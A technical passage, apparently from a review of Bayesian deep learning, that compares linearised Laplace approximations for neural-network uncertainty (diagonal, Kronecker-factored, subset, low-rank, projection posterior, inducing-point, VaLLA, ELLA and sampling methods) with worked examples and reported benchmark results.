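Ibata and colleagues compared their mass estimate with one from long-run sampling of a different model, a smooth curve with eight coefficients, and the two intervals almost coincided. They also refitted their network to 48 simulated datasets, starting each time from the original fit. The fitted curves varied 13% more than the linear approximation predicted, and 30% more in 12 refits from the usual starting point. For a quantity that depends on the slope of the curve, the excess was 36% and 127% respectively. Refitting measures how the estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated, not posterior uncertainty, but the excess shows that the linear approximation misses some of the variation.

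The linearised prediction can also fail completely. Suppose the observation in the example is y = 0.1 instead of 1. The improvement in fit is now too small to justify moving the weights away from zero, so the MAP estimate is (0, 0). The Jacobian there is zero, so the linearised process has zero variance at x = 1.

| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.05 | 0.06 |
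| Laplace Gaussian, linearised network | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace Gaussian, original network | 0 | 1 |

The linearised network's output is zero at every x, with no uncertainty. The original network gives the same distribution as the prior, as if there had been no observation. The ratio Q is zero along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so testing those directions gives a warning. But the curvature is now the same in every direction, so a program could equally well test w₁ and w₂ separately. That test would give no warning, because changing one weight while the other is zero leaves the output at zero.

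## What is lost when the parameter covariance is simplified?

Simplifying the parameter covariance can make the error bars too narrow or too wide, depending on the method and sometimes on the input. Simplification is hard to avoid for a large network, because the full covariance A⁻¹ of P parameters has P² entries.

The table shows the usual reductions for a network with 90 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 units and one output, which has 98,801 parameters. Each reduction shrinks the matrix over parameters, whereas inducing points, covered in the next section, summarise the data.

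| Covariance | What it leaves out | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | 9.8 billion |
| Diagonal | All correlations between parameters | 98,801 |
| Kronecker-factored | Correlations between layers, and some of those within a layer | 249,485 |
| Last layer | Uncertainty about all earlier layers | 40,401 |
| Subset of 1,000 parameters | Uncertainty about all other parameters | 1 million |
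| Low rank, 50 directions | Uncertainty, or the effect of the data, in all other directions | 4.9 million |

We can calculate the errors for the earlier line f = θ₁x + θ₂, with one observation at x = 1/3 and posterior precision A = [2, 3; 3, 10]. The next table gives the variance of the function value under several simplifications.

| Covariance | x = 1/3 | x = 1 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.101 | 0.545 | 1.636 |
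| Diagonal | 0.156 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Slope θ₁ only | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Intercept θ₂ only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Direction of highest curvature only | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.036 |
| Projection posterior | 0 | 0.400 | 1.600 |

### Diagonal covariance

The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, here 2 and 10, and inverts each one. The approximate variance at x is then x²/2 + 1/10, which is slightly too large at x = 1 and far too small at x = −1.

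The approximation makes two errors. First, it underestimates the variance of each parameter, which narrows the error bars. Under the full posterior, the slope has variance 10/11 and the intercept 2/11, but inverting the diagonal entries gives 1/2 and 1/10, the variances each parameter would have if we knew the other. Second, it ignores the negative correlation between slope and intercept. At x = 1, a steep slope tends to come with a low intercept and the two partly cancel, so ignoring the correlation widens the error bars. At x = −1, the correlation adds to the variance, so ignoring it narrows them further.

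With many parameters, a diagonal covariance can lose almost all the information in the data. Suppose f(x) = (θ₁ + … + θ_P)x/√P, with independent standard normal parameters and one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 1/9. The observation reduces the variance of f(1) from 1 to 0.1. But it constrains only the sum of the parameters, and adds only 9/P to each diagonal entry of the precision matrix. With 1,000 parameters, an approximation that keeps only those diagonal entries gives f(1) a variance of 0.991, almost the same as before the observation. Mean-field variational inference can fail in a similar way in very wide networks, as shown earlier.

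### Kronecker-factored covariance

The Kronecker-factored approximation treats the layers as independent but keeps some correlations within each one. For one training example, let a be the vector of inputs to a layer, and b the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's pre-activations. The derivative with respect to the weight from input j to unit i is then bᵢaⱼ. Each entry of the example's contribution to the GGN matrix is the product of an entry of aaᵀ and an entry of bbᵀ. The contribution is therefore a Kronecker product of these two smaller matrices and can be recovered by storing only them.

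The Kronecker factorization is exact for one example with one output, but a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. The approximation therefore replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two units and two training examples, and the prior and noise variances are 1. In the first example, only input 1 is active and the network's output depends only on unit 1. In the second, only input 2 is active and the output depends only on unit 2. All the nonzero entries of a and b are 1. The data therefore add 1 to the precision of the weights 1→1 and 2→2, and nothing to that of 1→2 and 2→1. The averages of aaᵀ and bbᵀ are both half the identity matrix, so the approximation adds 2 · ½ · ½ = ½ to the precision of all four weights. This gives each weight a variance of 0.67, but the correct variance is 0.5 for 1→1 and 2→2,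 and 1 for the other two.

The factorisation is exact for the straight line because b is 1 for every example. In general, though, *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) lists no error bound for the diagonal, Kronecker-factored or last-layer approximation.

### Fixing most of the parameters

Subset methods fix most parameters at their trained values and treat only the rest as uncertain. The precision matrix is the block of A for the uncertain parameters. Last-layer methods, one kind of subset method, give two inputs the same variance whenever the hidden layers map both to the same features, however different the inputs are.

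Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that no subset method can overestimate the variance of the full linearised posterior. Adding parameters to a subset never increases the shortfall. Their Theorem 1 concerns an idealised variance, averaged over inputs, in which expected values replace averages over the training data. They prove a similar result for binary classification, where they divide the logit's variance by the noise variance of the label's equivalent observation.

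The same ordering holds at every single input, by a short argument. Let j be the Jacobian at the new input. The full variance is

jA⁻¹jᵀ = the maximum over all vectors v of 2jv − vᵀAv

since the maximum is at v = A⁻¹jᵀ. A subset method gives the maximum over only those v that are zero outside the subset. Restricting the choice of v cannot raise the maximum, and enlarging the subset cannot lower it.

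In the example, the variance at x = 1 is 0.5 if we keep only the slope and 0.1 if we keep only the intercept, both below 0.545. This assumes that the prior variance stays the same. If we keep only the slope and raise its prior variance from 1 to 10, the variance at x = 1 becomes 0.909, which is too large.

### Which parameters to keep

An earlier rule by Daxberger and colleagues keeps the most uncertain parameters, which are those with the smallest diagonal entries in the precision matrix. Raha and colleagues propose nearly the opposite. Their first rule, Gradient-Laplace, keeps the k parameters with the largest average squared derivative of the network's output over a reference dataset.

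To see why this can work, suppose we keep a single parameter whose average squared derivative over the n training inputs is q. With noise variance σ² and prior variance s², its average contribution to the predictive variance is q/(nq/σ² + 1/s²), which increases with q. A parameter with tiny derivatives contributes little, even though its value is very uncertain, because changing it hardly affects the output.

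This reasoning applies to inputs similar to the reference data. In the line example, the derivatives at the training input are 1/3 for the slope and 1 for the intercept, so Gradient-Laplace keeps the intercept. This gives a variance of 0.100 instead of 0.101 at the training input, but 0.1 instead of 1.636 at x = −1, where keeping the slope would have been better. The reference dataset can also be a set of test inputs, which helps if they differ from the training inputs.

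The second rule, Greedy-Laplace, starts with 2k candidates that the first rule selects. It repeatedly selects the candidate with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix, then integrates that parameter out and updates the matrix for the others. Raha and colleagues describe this as keeping the parameters with the greatest variability, but a large precision entry means a small conditional variance. A better justification is that the update lowers the entries of parameters whose effects overlap with those already selected, so the rule avoids selecting near-duplicates.

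They also prove that, as the dataset grows, Gradient-Laplace finds the best subset of size k with probability tending to 1, while the rule of Daxberger and colleagues finds the worst. The proof assumes that the prior variances are equal and that the derivatives, apart from their individual sizes, relate all parameters to each other in the same way. It also requires k³ log(P)/n to tend to zero. In their experiment on predicting the release year of songs, this ratio is already about 3 for the smallest subset, even if n counts all 463,715 training songs.

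The song experiment used the network with 98,801 parameters from the first table. Raha and colleagues measured the average gap between the predictive standard deviations of the full and the simplified posterior, for subsets of 50 to 10,000 parameters. The gap fell sharply with subset size under both new rules, but changed much less under the rule of Daxberger and colleagues and under the rule that keeps the last k parameters. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with residual networks of up to 1.7 million parameters, Greedy-Laplace's advantage over Gradient-Laplace grew with network size. On four small regression datasets, the Kronecker-factored approximation did better than the diagonal-based rule, but the new rules matched or beat it with moderately large subsets.

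A decision task shows how much reward an agent can lose because of the missing variance. In each of 16,000 rounds, an agent sees a random point in a disk and chooses one of five actions. The average reward is 1, except near the edge of the disk, where one action averages 50. The agent draws a reward for each action from its predictive distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so it needs wide enough error bars to try unfamiliar actions. The table shows the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, averaged over 25 runs.

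| Parameters kept | Loss with 100 kept | Loss with 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest diagonal entries | 47,185 | 33,796 |
| Last in the network | 35,340 | 30,556 |
| Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 | 8,212 |
| Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 | 8,617 |

An agent with no parameter uncertainty lost 43,299, and one with only last-layer uncertainty lost 30,266. The standard errors are around 6,000 to 8,000 for most results, but below 600 for the two new rules with 500 parameters. The advantage is therefore clear with 500 parameters but less clear with 100, and the order of the two new rules reversed when the high-reward region was larger.

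### Keeping a few directions

A low-rank method keeps the k directions in parameter space with the highest curvature, which are the leading eigenvectors of the GGN matrix. Each direction can involve all the parameters.

The treatment of the other directions matters more than the choice of k. If they keep their prior variance, the error bars are never too narrow and become exact once k reaches the rank of the GGN matrix. For the line, k = 1 is enough. If the other directions get zero variance instead, the error bars are never too wide. For the line, the only remaining variance is then the posterior variance of 1/11 along (1, 3), and the predictive variance at x = −1 falls from 1.636 to 0.036.

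*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* uses the version with zero variance outside the directions it keeps. In one test, a network with 2,701 parameters was trained on a noisy sum of two sine waves. With 50 directions, the linearised 95% intervals covered about 75% of held-out targets after training on 100 points, and about 40% after training on 1,000. The additional data shrank the variance in the directions that the method kept. Part of the shortfall arises because the intervals describe only the function, while the targets also contain noise, so even intervals from the full covariance would probably have covered fewer than 95% of the targets.

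To fix this, the paper divides the data's contribution to the precision by the number of observations. Two directions were then enough for 90% coverage on the sine data when samples were passed through the original network, and three were enough on a dataset of concrete strengths with a network of about a million parameters. But the division changes the posterior as well as the approximation. A thousand observations now have the same total weight as one, so the uncertainty no longer shrinks as data accumulate, and the calibration comes from choosing the number of directions on held-out data.

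### The projection posterior

Miani, Roy and Hauberg give zero variance to every parameter direction that changes a training output. All other directions keep the prior variance s². If Π is the projection onto the span of the training Jacobians, the covariance is s²(I − Π).

For the line with s² = 1, only the direction (3, −1) remains uncertain. Adding the variance from the direction (1, 3) restores the full variance, which at x = −1 is 1.6 + 0.036 = 1.636.

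The projection posterior therefore never overestimates the linearised variance. It underestimates the variance in any parameter direction by at most 1/(τ + 1/s²), where τ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the GGN matrix. For the line, this bound is 1/11. The approximation becomes exact as the observation noise goes to zero, so it suits clean data such as labelled images better than noisy measurements. It also needs more parameters than training outputs. With two observations at different inputs, a line has no free direction left, so the projection posterior has zero variance everywhere, however noisy the observations are.

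The prior variance has a simple formula. The approximate marginal likelihood is highest when s² = |θ_MAP|²/R, where R is the rank of the GGN matrix. (The paper prints this ratio as the prior precision, but maximising its own expression gives the variance.)

Miani and colleagues argue that the projection prevents underfitting because every sample from the linearised model reproduces the network's training outputs. They count any positive variance at a training input as underfitting. This is too strict for noisy regression data, where some uncertainty at the training inputs is correct and does not change the linearised model's mean. Their argument is stronger for classification, because averaging the softmax over uncertain logits changes the predicted probabilities.

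### Sampling by alternating projections

To draw a sample, we take a random vector ε from the prior and subtract the part that changes the training outputs, Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jε. With n examples and C outputs, JJᵀ has nC rows and is usually too large to invert. Miani and colleagues instead split the data into batches. A direction leaves all the training outputs unchanged exactly when it leaves the outputs of every batch unchanged. The algorithm removes the part of ε that changes the first batch's outputs, then the part that changes the second's, and so on, cycling through the batches repeatedly. John von Neumann proved that such alternating projections converge to the projection we want.

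Suppose two batches each contain one example, with Jacobians (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and start from ε = (0, 1, 2). The first projection leaves ε unchanged. The second gives (−0.5, 0.5, 2), and applying the first again gives (0, 0.5, 2). Each cycle halves the unwanted middle entry, so it is about 0.001 after ten cycles. The speed depends on the angle between the Jacobians, which is 45 degrees here. At an angle of about 6 degrees, a thousandfold reduction would take nearly 700 cycles.

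When there are many more parameters than training outputs, a cycle takes about as much computation as one pass through the data during training, and memory grows only in proportion to P. Miani and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers with 28 million parameters. For networks with many outputs, they also propose a version that needs less computation and preserves, to first order, each example's loss instead of all its outputs.

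The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 test images, with a prior variance of 1 for both projections.

| Method | Average confidence | Accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 95.2% | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Projection posterior | 95.2% | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Loss-preserving version | 70.1% | 85.5% | 2.643 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.4% | 89.4% | 0.406 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 93.4% | 87.2% | 0.465 |

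The projection posterior kept the network's accuracy but also its overconfidence. On two digit datasets and Fashion-MNIST, its test loss equalled the trained network's to three decimal places. Any benefit has to come from inputs that differ from the training data.

### Computing the variance with little memory

Detecting such inputs requires only the variance, without samples. If the columns of U are orthonormal and span the visible directions, the projection posterior with s² = 1 has variance

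|J(x)|² − |J(x)U|²

In practice, U holds only the k leading eigenvectors of the GGN matrix. For a network with 200 million parameters, storing 100 eigenvectors at four bytes per number would take 80 gigabytes.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, avoid storing full-length eigenvectors. The Lanczos algorithm finds leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the GGN matrix and making each result orthogonal to the previous two. It needs only three vectors in memory, but rounding errors gradually destroy the orthogonality, and the usual repair requires all the earlier vectors. Sketched Lanczos compresses each vector as soon as it is computed, using a random transformation that nearly preserves lengths and angles, and orthogonalises the compressed vectors at the end. Miani and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the same result as orthogonalising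 first and then compressing. For an error of ε, the compressed vectors take memory of order k²/ε² instead of kP, up to logarithmic factors.

The error matters most when the variance is small, because the score is then a difference between two numbers of similar size. Suppose |J(x)| = 1 and the true score is 0.01. An error of 0.05 in the length |J(x)U| could produce a score anywhere between −0.09 and 0.11.

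In tests of the method, each approximation had enough memory for three parameter vectors, and the measure was how well its score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The numbers below are the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parameters | Familiar / unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace |
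|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Digits / clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | Clothing / digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 4 million | Faces / food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 200 million | ImageNet / eight held-out classes, average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Sketching outperformed ordinary low-rank Laplace on the four larger networks because the same memory holds many more compressed eigenvectors. Deep ensembles scored 0.94, 0.92 and 0.46 on the first three rows. On the smallest network, both methods based on leading eigenvectors assigned lower uncertainty to clothing than to digits, which the network had been trained on, while the diagonal approximation separated the two well. Even on the largest network, sketching scored only 0.37 for one held-out class, odometers.

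## When can a few function values stand in for the whole dataset?

A few function values can stand in for the whole dataset when they determine, at least nearly, the function's values at all the training inputs. This matters because the function-space form of linearised Laplace needs a matrix with a row and a column for each pair of training example and output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the matrix would have 500,000 rows and columns and take up a terabyte at four bytes per number.

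### Inducing points

Inducing points are M chosen inputs, and u is the vector of the function's values at those inputs. The inducing-point approximation uses all the data to update the distribution of u, but keeps the prior's conditional distribution of the rest of the function given u.

Let K_zz be the M × M matrix of kernel values between inducing points, k_z the vector of kernel values between the inducing points and the new input x⋆, and kᵢ the same vector for training input xᵢ. The prior mean is m(x), and Λᵢ is the loss curvature of example i, which is 1/σ² in regression. The data enter through two sums:

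B = Λ₁k₁k₁ᵀ + … + Λₙkₙkₙᵀ

b = Λ₁(y₁ − m(x₁))k₁ + … + Λₙ(yₙ − m(xₙ))kₙ

For Gaussian noise, the best approximation of this form, which Michalis Titsias derived in 2009, predicts

mean of f(x⋆) = m(x⋆) + k_zᵀ(K_zz + B)⁻¹b

variance of f(x⋆) = [k(x⋆, x⋆) − k_zᵀK_zz⁻¹k_z] + k_zᵀ(K_zz + B)⁻¹k_z

The bracket is the variance f(x⋆) would still have if we knew u exactly, and the last term comes from uncertainty about u. Once the kernel values are available, summing B takes time proportional to nM² and inverting the matrices takes time proportional to M³. With 50,000 observations of a single output and 1,000 inducing points, nM² is 2,500 times smaller than the n³ of exact prediction. B and b also keep the same dimensions however many examples we add to them.

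### When the reduction is exact

The sparse prediction is exact if u determines the function's value at every training input. The targets then depend on the function only through u, so once we know u, they give no further information about the function's other values. Placing an inducing point at every training input always meets this condition, but it saves no computation.

Some kernels need far fewer inducing points. Under the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ + 1, every function is a straight line, so its values at two distinct inputs determine it everywhere. Two inducing points therefore reproduce the full posterior for any amount of data. One is not enough, because lines with different slopes can pass through the same point.

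Suppose we have observations at x = 1, 2 and 3, with noise variance 1. The table gives the posterior variance of the function value, which doesn't depend on the targets.

| What we use | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.625 | 0.292 | 1.292 |
| Inducing points at 1 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.292 | 1.292 |
| One inducing point at 2 | 0.811 | 0.284 | 1.720 |
| Only the observations at 1 and 3 | 0.647 | 0.412 | 1.588 |
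| Only the observation at 2 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 3.500 |

With one inducing point at 2, the variance at x = 0 and x = 4 cannot fall below 0.8, however many observations there are. At x = 2 the variance is slightly too small, because the approximation ignores the tilt and treats the observation at x = 1 as a measurement of 0.6 · f(2), which overstates how much that observation reveals about f(2).

Just as two function values determine the line, the values at P inducing points determine all P parameters of a linearised network if the Jacobians at those points are linearly independent. But P is usually larger than the number of training points, so exact reduction rarely helps with a real network.

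### How many inducing points are enough?

The eigenvalues of the full kernel matrix K limit how good an approximation with M inducing points can be. The variance that remains when we know u, summed over all the training inputs, is at least the sum of all the eigenvalues except the M largest. For the line, K has only two nonzero eigenvalues, so two inducing points can reduce the remaining variance to zero.

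If each eigenvalue is half the one before, 20 well-placed inducing points could leave as little as a millionth of the total prior variance unexplained. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², 20 points leave at least 3%, and reaching a millionth takes about 600,000 points.

We need fewer inducing points when the observations are noisy. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, observations with noise variance σ² reduce the function's variance from λ to λσ²/(λ + σ²). With σ² = 1 and λ = 0.01, the variance falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099, so we lose little by leaving that direction at its prior. The number of inducing points we need is roughly the number of eigenvalues that are not small compared with the noise variance.

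More data from the same source raises the number of inducing points needed, because the large eigenvalues grow in proportion to n. Doubling the dataset adds only one inducing point if each eigenvalue is half the previous one, but multiplies the number by about 1.4 if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i².

### Dropping most of the data

The simplest reduction is to condition on a random subset of M training examples and ignore the others. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer do this in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, using the trained network's output as the mean. Building and inverting the kernel matrix takes time proportional to M²P + M³, and each prediction takes time proportional to MP + M².

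For a fixed network and prior, dropping data can only increase the linearised variance, because every example adds to the posterior precision. But in their experiments, a subset of 50 examples improved on the trained network alone, and larger subsets always did better. With 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the test loss was 0.555, compared with 0.605 for the network alone and 0.601 for linearised Laplace with a Kronecker-factored covariance. The calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.066 and 0.084 respectively. They suggest that the subset method was better calibrated because it keeps all the correlations between parameters.

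As in their other tests, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer tuned the prior variance, and a smaller variance can make up for some of the missing examples. Later tests without this tuning gave much worse results for subsets, as the tables below show.

### Keeping a contribution from every example

Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, also choose M training inputs at random, but use them as inducing points, so that every example contributes to the sums. Each example is represented by two quantities, called dual parameters: the loss curvature Λᵢ and −gᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss at the network's output. The algorithm is:

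1. Train the network and compute gᵢ and Λᵢ for every example.
2. Choose the inducing points and compute K_zz.
3. Go through the data once in batches, adding up B and the vector a = −(g₁k₁ + … + gₙkₙ).
4. Predict with mean k_zᵀK_zz⁻¹a and the sparse variance given above.

The third step takes time proportional to nM², plus the time to compute the kernel, and needs no further optimisation. When there are several outputs, the method treats them as independent of one another.

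The formula for the mean comes from the condition that the gradient of the regularised loss is zero at θ_MAP. This gives θ_MAP = −s²Jᵀg, and multiplying by J(x) gives

J(x)θ_MAP = −[g₁k(x, x₁) + … + gₙk(x, xₙ)]

The sparse mean replaces each k(x, xᵢ) with its approximation k_zᵀK_zz⁻¹kᵢ, so it approximates J(x)θ_MAP. As shown earlier, J(x)θ_MAP generally differs from the network's output.

Scannell and colleagues therefore also tested a version that keeps the network's output as the mean. The table compares both versions with subsets of the same size, using 3,200 images and the prior variance from training.

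| Method | Fashion-MNIST test loss | CIFAR-10 test loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.23 | 0.69 | 77.0% |
| Subset, network's output as mean | 0.47 | 0.90 | 76.1% |
| Subset, Gaussian process mean | 0.79 | 1.08 | 69.8% |
| Dual parameters, network's output as mean | 0.31 | 0.79 | 76.6% |
| Dual parameters, Gaussian process mean | 0.29 | 0.72 | 78.5% |

Including all the data helped in every comparison with a subset, but the trained network alone still had the lowest loss on both datasets.

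On small classification datasets, as M was reduced from the whole training set to 1% of it, the method's loss stayed near its full-data value down to a much smaller M than the subset method's did. This tests the method fairly directly against the unreduced process, although it compares test losses and not variances. On a household electricity dataset with more than a million examples, the method had an average loss of −0.153 and took about 6,100 seconds. An ordinary sparse Gaussian process had an average loss of 0.024 and took about 12,000 seconds, and its loss varied widely between runs.

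The matrix inversions can be numerically unstable, because inducing points with similar Jacobians make K_zz nearly singular. Scannell and colleagues trained in single precision but had to switch to double precision for these calculations.

### Adding new data without retraining

Since B and a are sums over examples, new examples only add terms, and the old data are no longer needed. Scannell and colleagues tested this on three regression datasets, using the average negative log predictive density as the loss.

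| Dataset | Time to update | Time to retrain | Loss after updating | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 0.04 s | 18.2 s | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Boston house prices | 0.02 s | 7.5 s | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Protein structure | 0.82 s | 30.6 s | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Updating recovered most of the benefit of retraining in a small fraction of the time, but it brought no improvement in initial experiments on images. The suspected cause is that the kernel is inaccurate away from the original training data. The kernel comes from a linearisation at the old weights, and an update does not change it.

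The update of B is exact for Gaussian noise, given the inducing points and the kernel, but the printed update of a is not. When the mean prediction changes, the slopes of the old examples should change too, but a still contains their old values. Suppose a function value has prior variance 1, and we observe a target of 1 with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is 1/2 and the slope is −1/2. An identical second observation also has slope −1/2, so adding the slopes gives a mean of 1, but the correct posterior mean is 2/3. Adding terms to b instead of a gives 2/3, because b contains targets rather than slopes.

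The same summary can stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks. Scannell and colleagues trained a network on pairs of digits, one pair at a time. From each pair they kept only some inducing points, the network's outputs there and a weighting matrix built from B. While training on later pairs, they penalised changes in those outputs, weighted by the matrix. With 40 stored images per pair, the final accuracy over all ten digits was 89.2%. Without the weighting matrix it was 87.5%, so the stored function values provided most of the benefit. Three methods that instead restrict changes in the network's weights reached only 20% to 22%.

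### Variational linearised Laplace

A sparse Gaussian process normally uses the same inducing points for its mean and its variance, so a poor choice of points can spoil a good network's predictions. Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, introduced a method called VaLLA that avoids this. It uses separate inducing points for the mean and the variance. With enough points for the mean, the sparse process can match the network's output as closely as we like, provided that output is in the space of functions that the kernel generates. Whether this holds for the neural tangent kernel is unknown. In practice VaLLA simply uses the network's output as the mean and fits only the variance:

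variance of f(x⋆) = k(x⋆, x⋆) − k_zᵀ(W⁻¹ + K_zz)⁻¹k_z

Here W is an adjustable M × M matrix. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, a thesis chapter on VaLLA and related methods, proves that for Gaussian noise the best choice is W = K_zz⁻¹BK_zz⁻¹. Substituting this W gives the sparse variance from the start of the section, which becomes the full linearised variance when there is an inducing point at every training input.

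VaLLA learns W and the positions of the inducing points by gradient steps on small batches, instead of computing W from all the data. The time per step grows as M³ but does not depend on n. On a dataset of about three million taxi trips, one run stopped after 500,000 examples.

Learning the prior variance in the same way can drive it to zero. The usual variational objective averages the log-likelihood over the function's distribution, and any positive variance at a training input lowers that average. In an ordinary Gaussian process, a tiny prior variance would also prevent the mean from fitting the data, which limits how far the variance shrinks. VaLLA's mean is fixed, so this limit doesn't apply.

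VaLLA therefore uses the logarithm of the average likelihood. If the network's error on an example is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, this term is highest when the function's variance is 0.75, because the total variance then equals the squared error. But errors on training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data, so the learned variance can become too small. VaLLA needs a validation set to decide when to stop training.

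The chapter compares VaLLA with the full linearised process on one-dimensional problems. When both used the same prior and noise variances, VaLLA's error bars were generally a little too wide, and with 20 inducing points they closely followed those of the full process. When VaLLA learned the prior variance itself, the error bars tended to be too narrow.

On larger regression problems, the full process was infeasible to compute, and different measures of quality gave conflicting results. For predicting the release years of songs, VaLLA with 200 inducing points reduced the test loss from 3.674 to 3.493. On a score that generalises absolute error to whole distributions, VaLLA's 5.03 was slightly better than the network's 5.06 but worse than last-layer Laplace's 4.95.

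### Nyström features

Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace the kernel by an inner product of K features, with K often as low as 20. Their method, ELLA, also keeps the network's output as the mean. It finds the features by the Nyström method, which estimates a kernel's leading eigenfunctions from a sample of inputs:

1. Draw M random pairs of a training input and an output, such as an image and a class. Let J̃ be the matrix of their Jacobians.
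2. Find the K largest eigenvalues λₖ of J̃J̃ᵀ and their eigenvectors uₖ.
3. Turn each eigenvector into a direction in parameter space, vₖ = J̃ᵀuₖ/√λₖ.
4. For any input x, compute the features φ(x) = (J(x)v₁, …, J(x)v_K).
5. Add up the K × K matrix G = φ(x₁)ᵀΛ₁φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)ᵀΛₙφ(xₙ) + I/s².
6. Predict with covariance φ(x)G⁻¹φ(x′)ᵀ.

Forward-mode differentiation computes each product J(x)vₖ in one forward pass, without storing the Jacobian. The method therefore needs K passes for every training example and every prediction. It must also store the K directions in parameter space, which takes 4.8 gigabytes for 20 directions and 60 million parameters.

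Deng and colleagues prove that the gap from the full linearised process shrinks quickly as the kernel approximation improves. They also note that sparse variational Gaussian processes are algebraically related to the Nyström method. The two still give different variances. Because the directions vₖ are orthonormal, ELLA's variance is what the full calculation would give if the parameters could move only along those K directions. It cannot exceed the full linearised variance, by the argument used earlier for subsets of parameters.

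If both methods use the same M points and ELLA keeps all M eigenvectors, ELLA's variance equals the last term of the inducing-point formula. ELLA omits the bracketed term, which is the prior variance that the chosen points do not explain. In the line example, with x = 2 as the only sampled input, ELLA gives a variance of 0.011 at x = 0. The exact value is 0.625, and one inducing point gives 0.811. In the thesis chapter's one-dimensional tests, ELLA also underestimated the variance and needed more points than VaLLA to approach the full process.

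This probably also explains why ELLA can become overconfident as it processes more data. Each new example shrinks the variance in the K directions, and ELLA has no variance in any other direction. Deng and colleagues stop adding data when the validation loss starts to rise.

### Sampling by optimisation

Antorán and colleagues avoid both the large matrix and the low-rank approximation by drawing samples from the linearised posterior. Each sample is the solution of a regularised least-squares problem with random targets:

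1. Draw a parameter vector θ₀ from the prior N(0, s²I).
2. For each training example, draw noise εᵢ with variance 1/Λᵢ.
3. Find the θ that minimises Λ₁(J(x₁)θ − ε₁)² + … + Λₙ(J(xₙ)θ − εₙ)² + |θ − θ₀|²/s².
4. Add J(x)θ to the network's output at x.

To see why this works, set the gradient to zero. The solution is

θ = A⁻¹(JᵀΛε + θ₀/s²)

where A = JᵀΛJ + I/s² is the posterior precision. The vector in brackets has covariance JᵀΛJ + I/s², which is A again, so θ has covariance A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, as required. With one parameter, one observation and all variances equal to 1, the solution is (ε + θ₀)/2, which has variance 1/2, the correct posterior variance.

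Stochastic gradient descent solves the problem in small batches, so the memory needed for each sample grows only in proportion to P. The network's mean is unchanged, and the only errors in the covariance come from incomplete optimisation and the limited number of samples. With 64 samples, the estimated variance at an input has a relative standard error of about 18%. But drawing one sample can take as much computation as training the original network, according to the thesis chapter. Choosing the prior variance takes more computation still, because the method alternates between drawing samples and adjusting the variance.

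Given the prior variance, sampling is the closest of these methods to the full linearised process, but it does not always have the lowest test loss. In the chapter's tests on handwritten digits, its loss was 0.087, compared with 0.076 for both ELLA and the network alone, and 0.075 for VaLLA. It was the best at recognising unfamiliar images, giving a picture of clothing a higher uncertainty than a digit 95% of the time, compared with 92% for VaLLA and 91% for ELLA and the network alone.

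### Fixing the mean and changing the kernel

The methods so far all need the network's Jacobians, which makes VaLLA impractical for very large problems. The fixed-mean Gaussian process, also from the thesis chapter, keeps the network's output as the mean but uses a different kernel. A kernel is universal if its combinations can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, as those of the squared exponential kernel can. With a universal kernel, a Gaussian process can have a mean as close as we like to any continuous network's output, so the method doesn't need VaLLA's unproved assumption about that output.

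The algorithm fits W, the inducing points and the kernel's settings on small batches. Each step takes time proportional to M³ plus the batch size times M². To stop the variance from shrinking to zero, the algorithm also fits a second Gaussian process to the same data, with the same kernel and variance but an adjustable mean. A kernel with almost no prior variance would then fit badly. For images, the kernel combines the distance between inputs, the similarity of their last hidden features and a learned matrix of relations between classes.

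Because this process has a different prior, adding inducing points does not bring it closer to the linearised predictive. That may be an advantage, because on a one-dimensional problem its error bars looked similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the original network, while those from linearised Laplace were too wide between clusters of data. But the process was worse than VaLLA and ELLA at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The chapter attributes this to the choice of kernel.

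### Results on image classifiers

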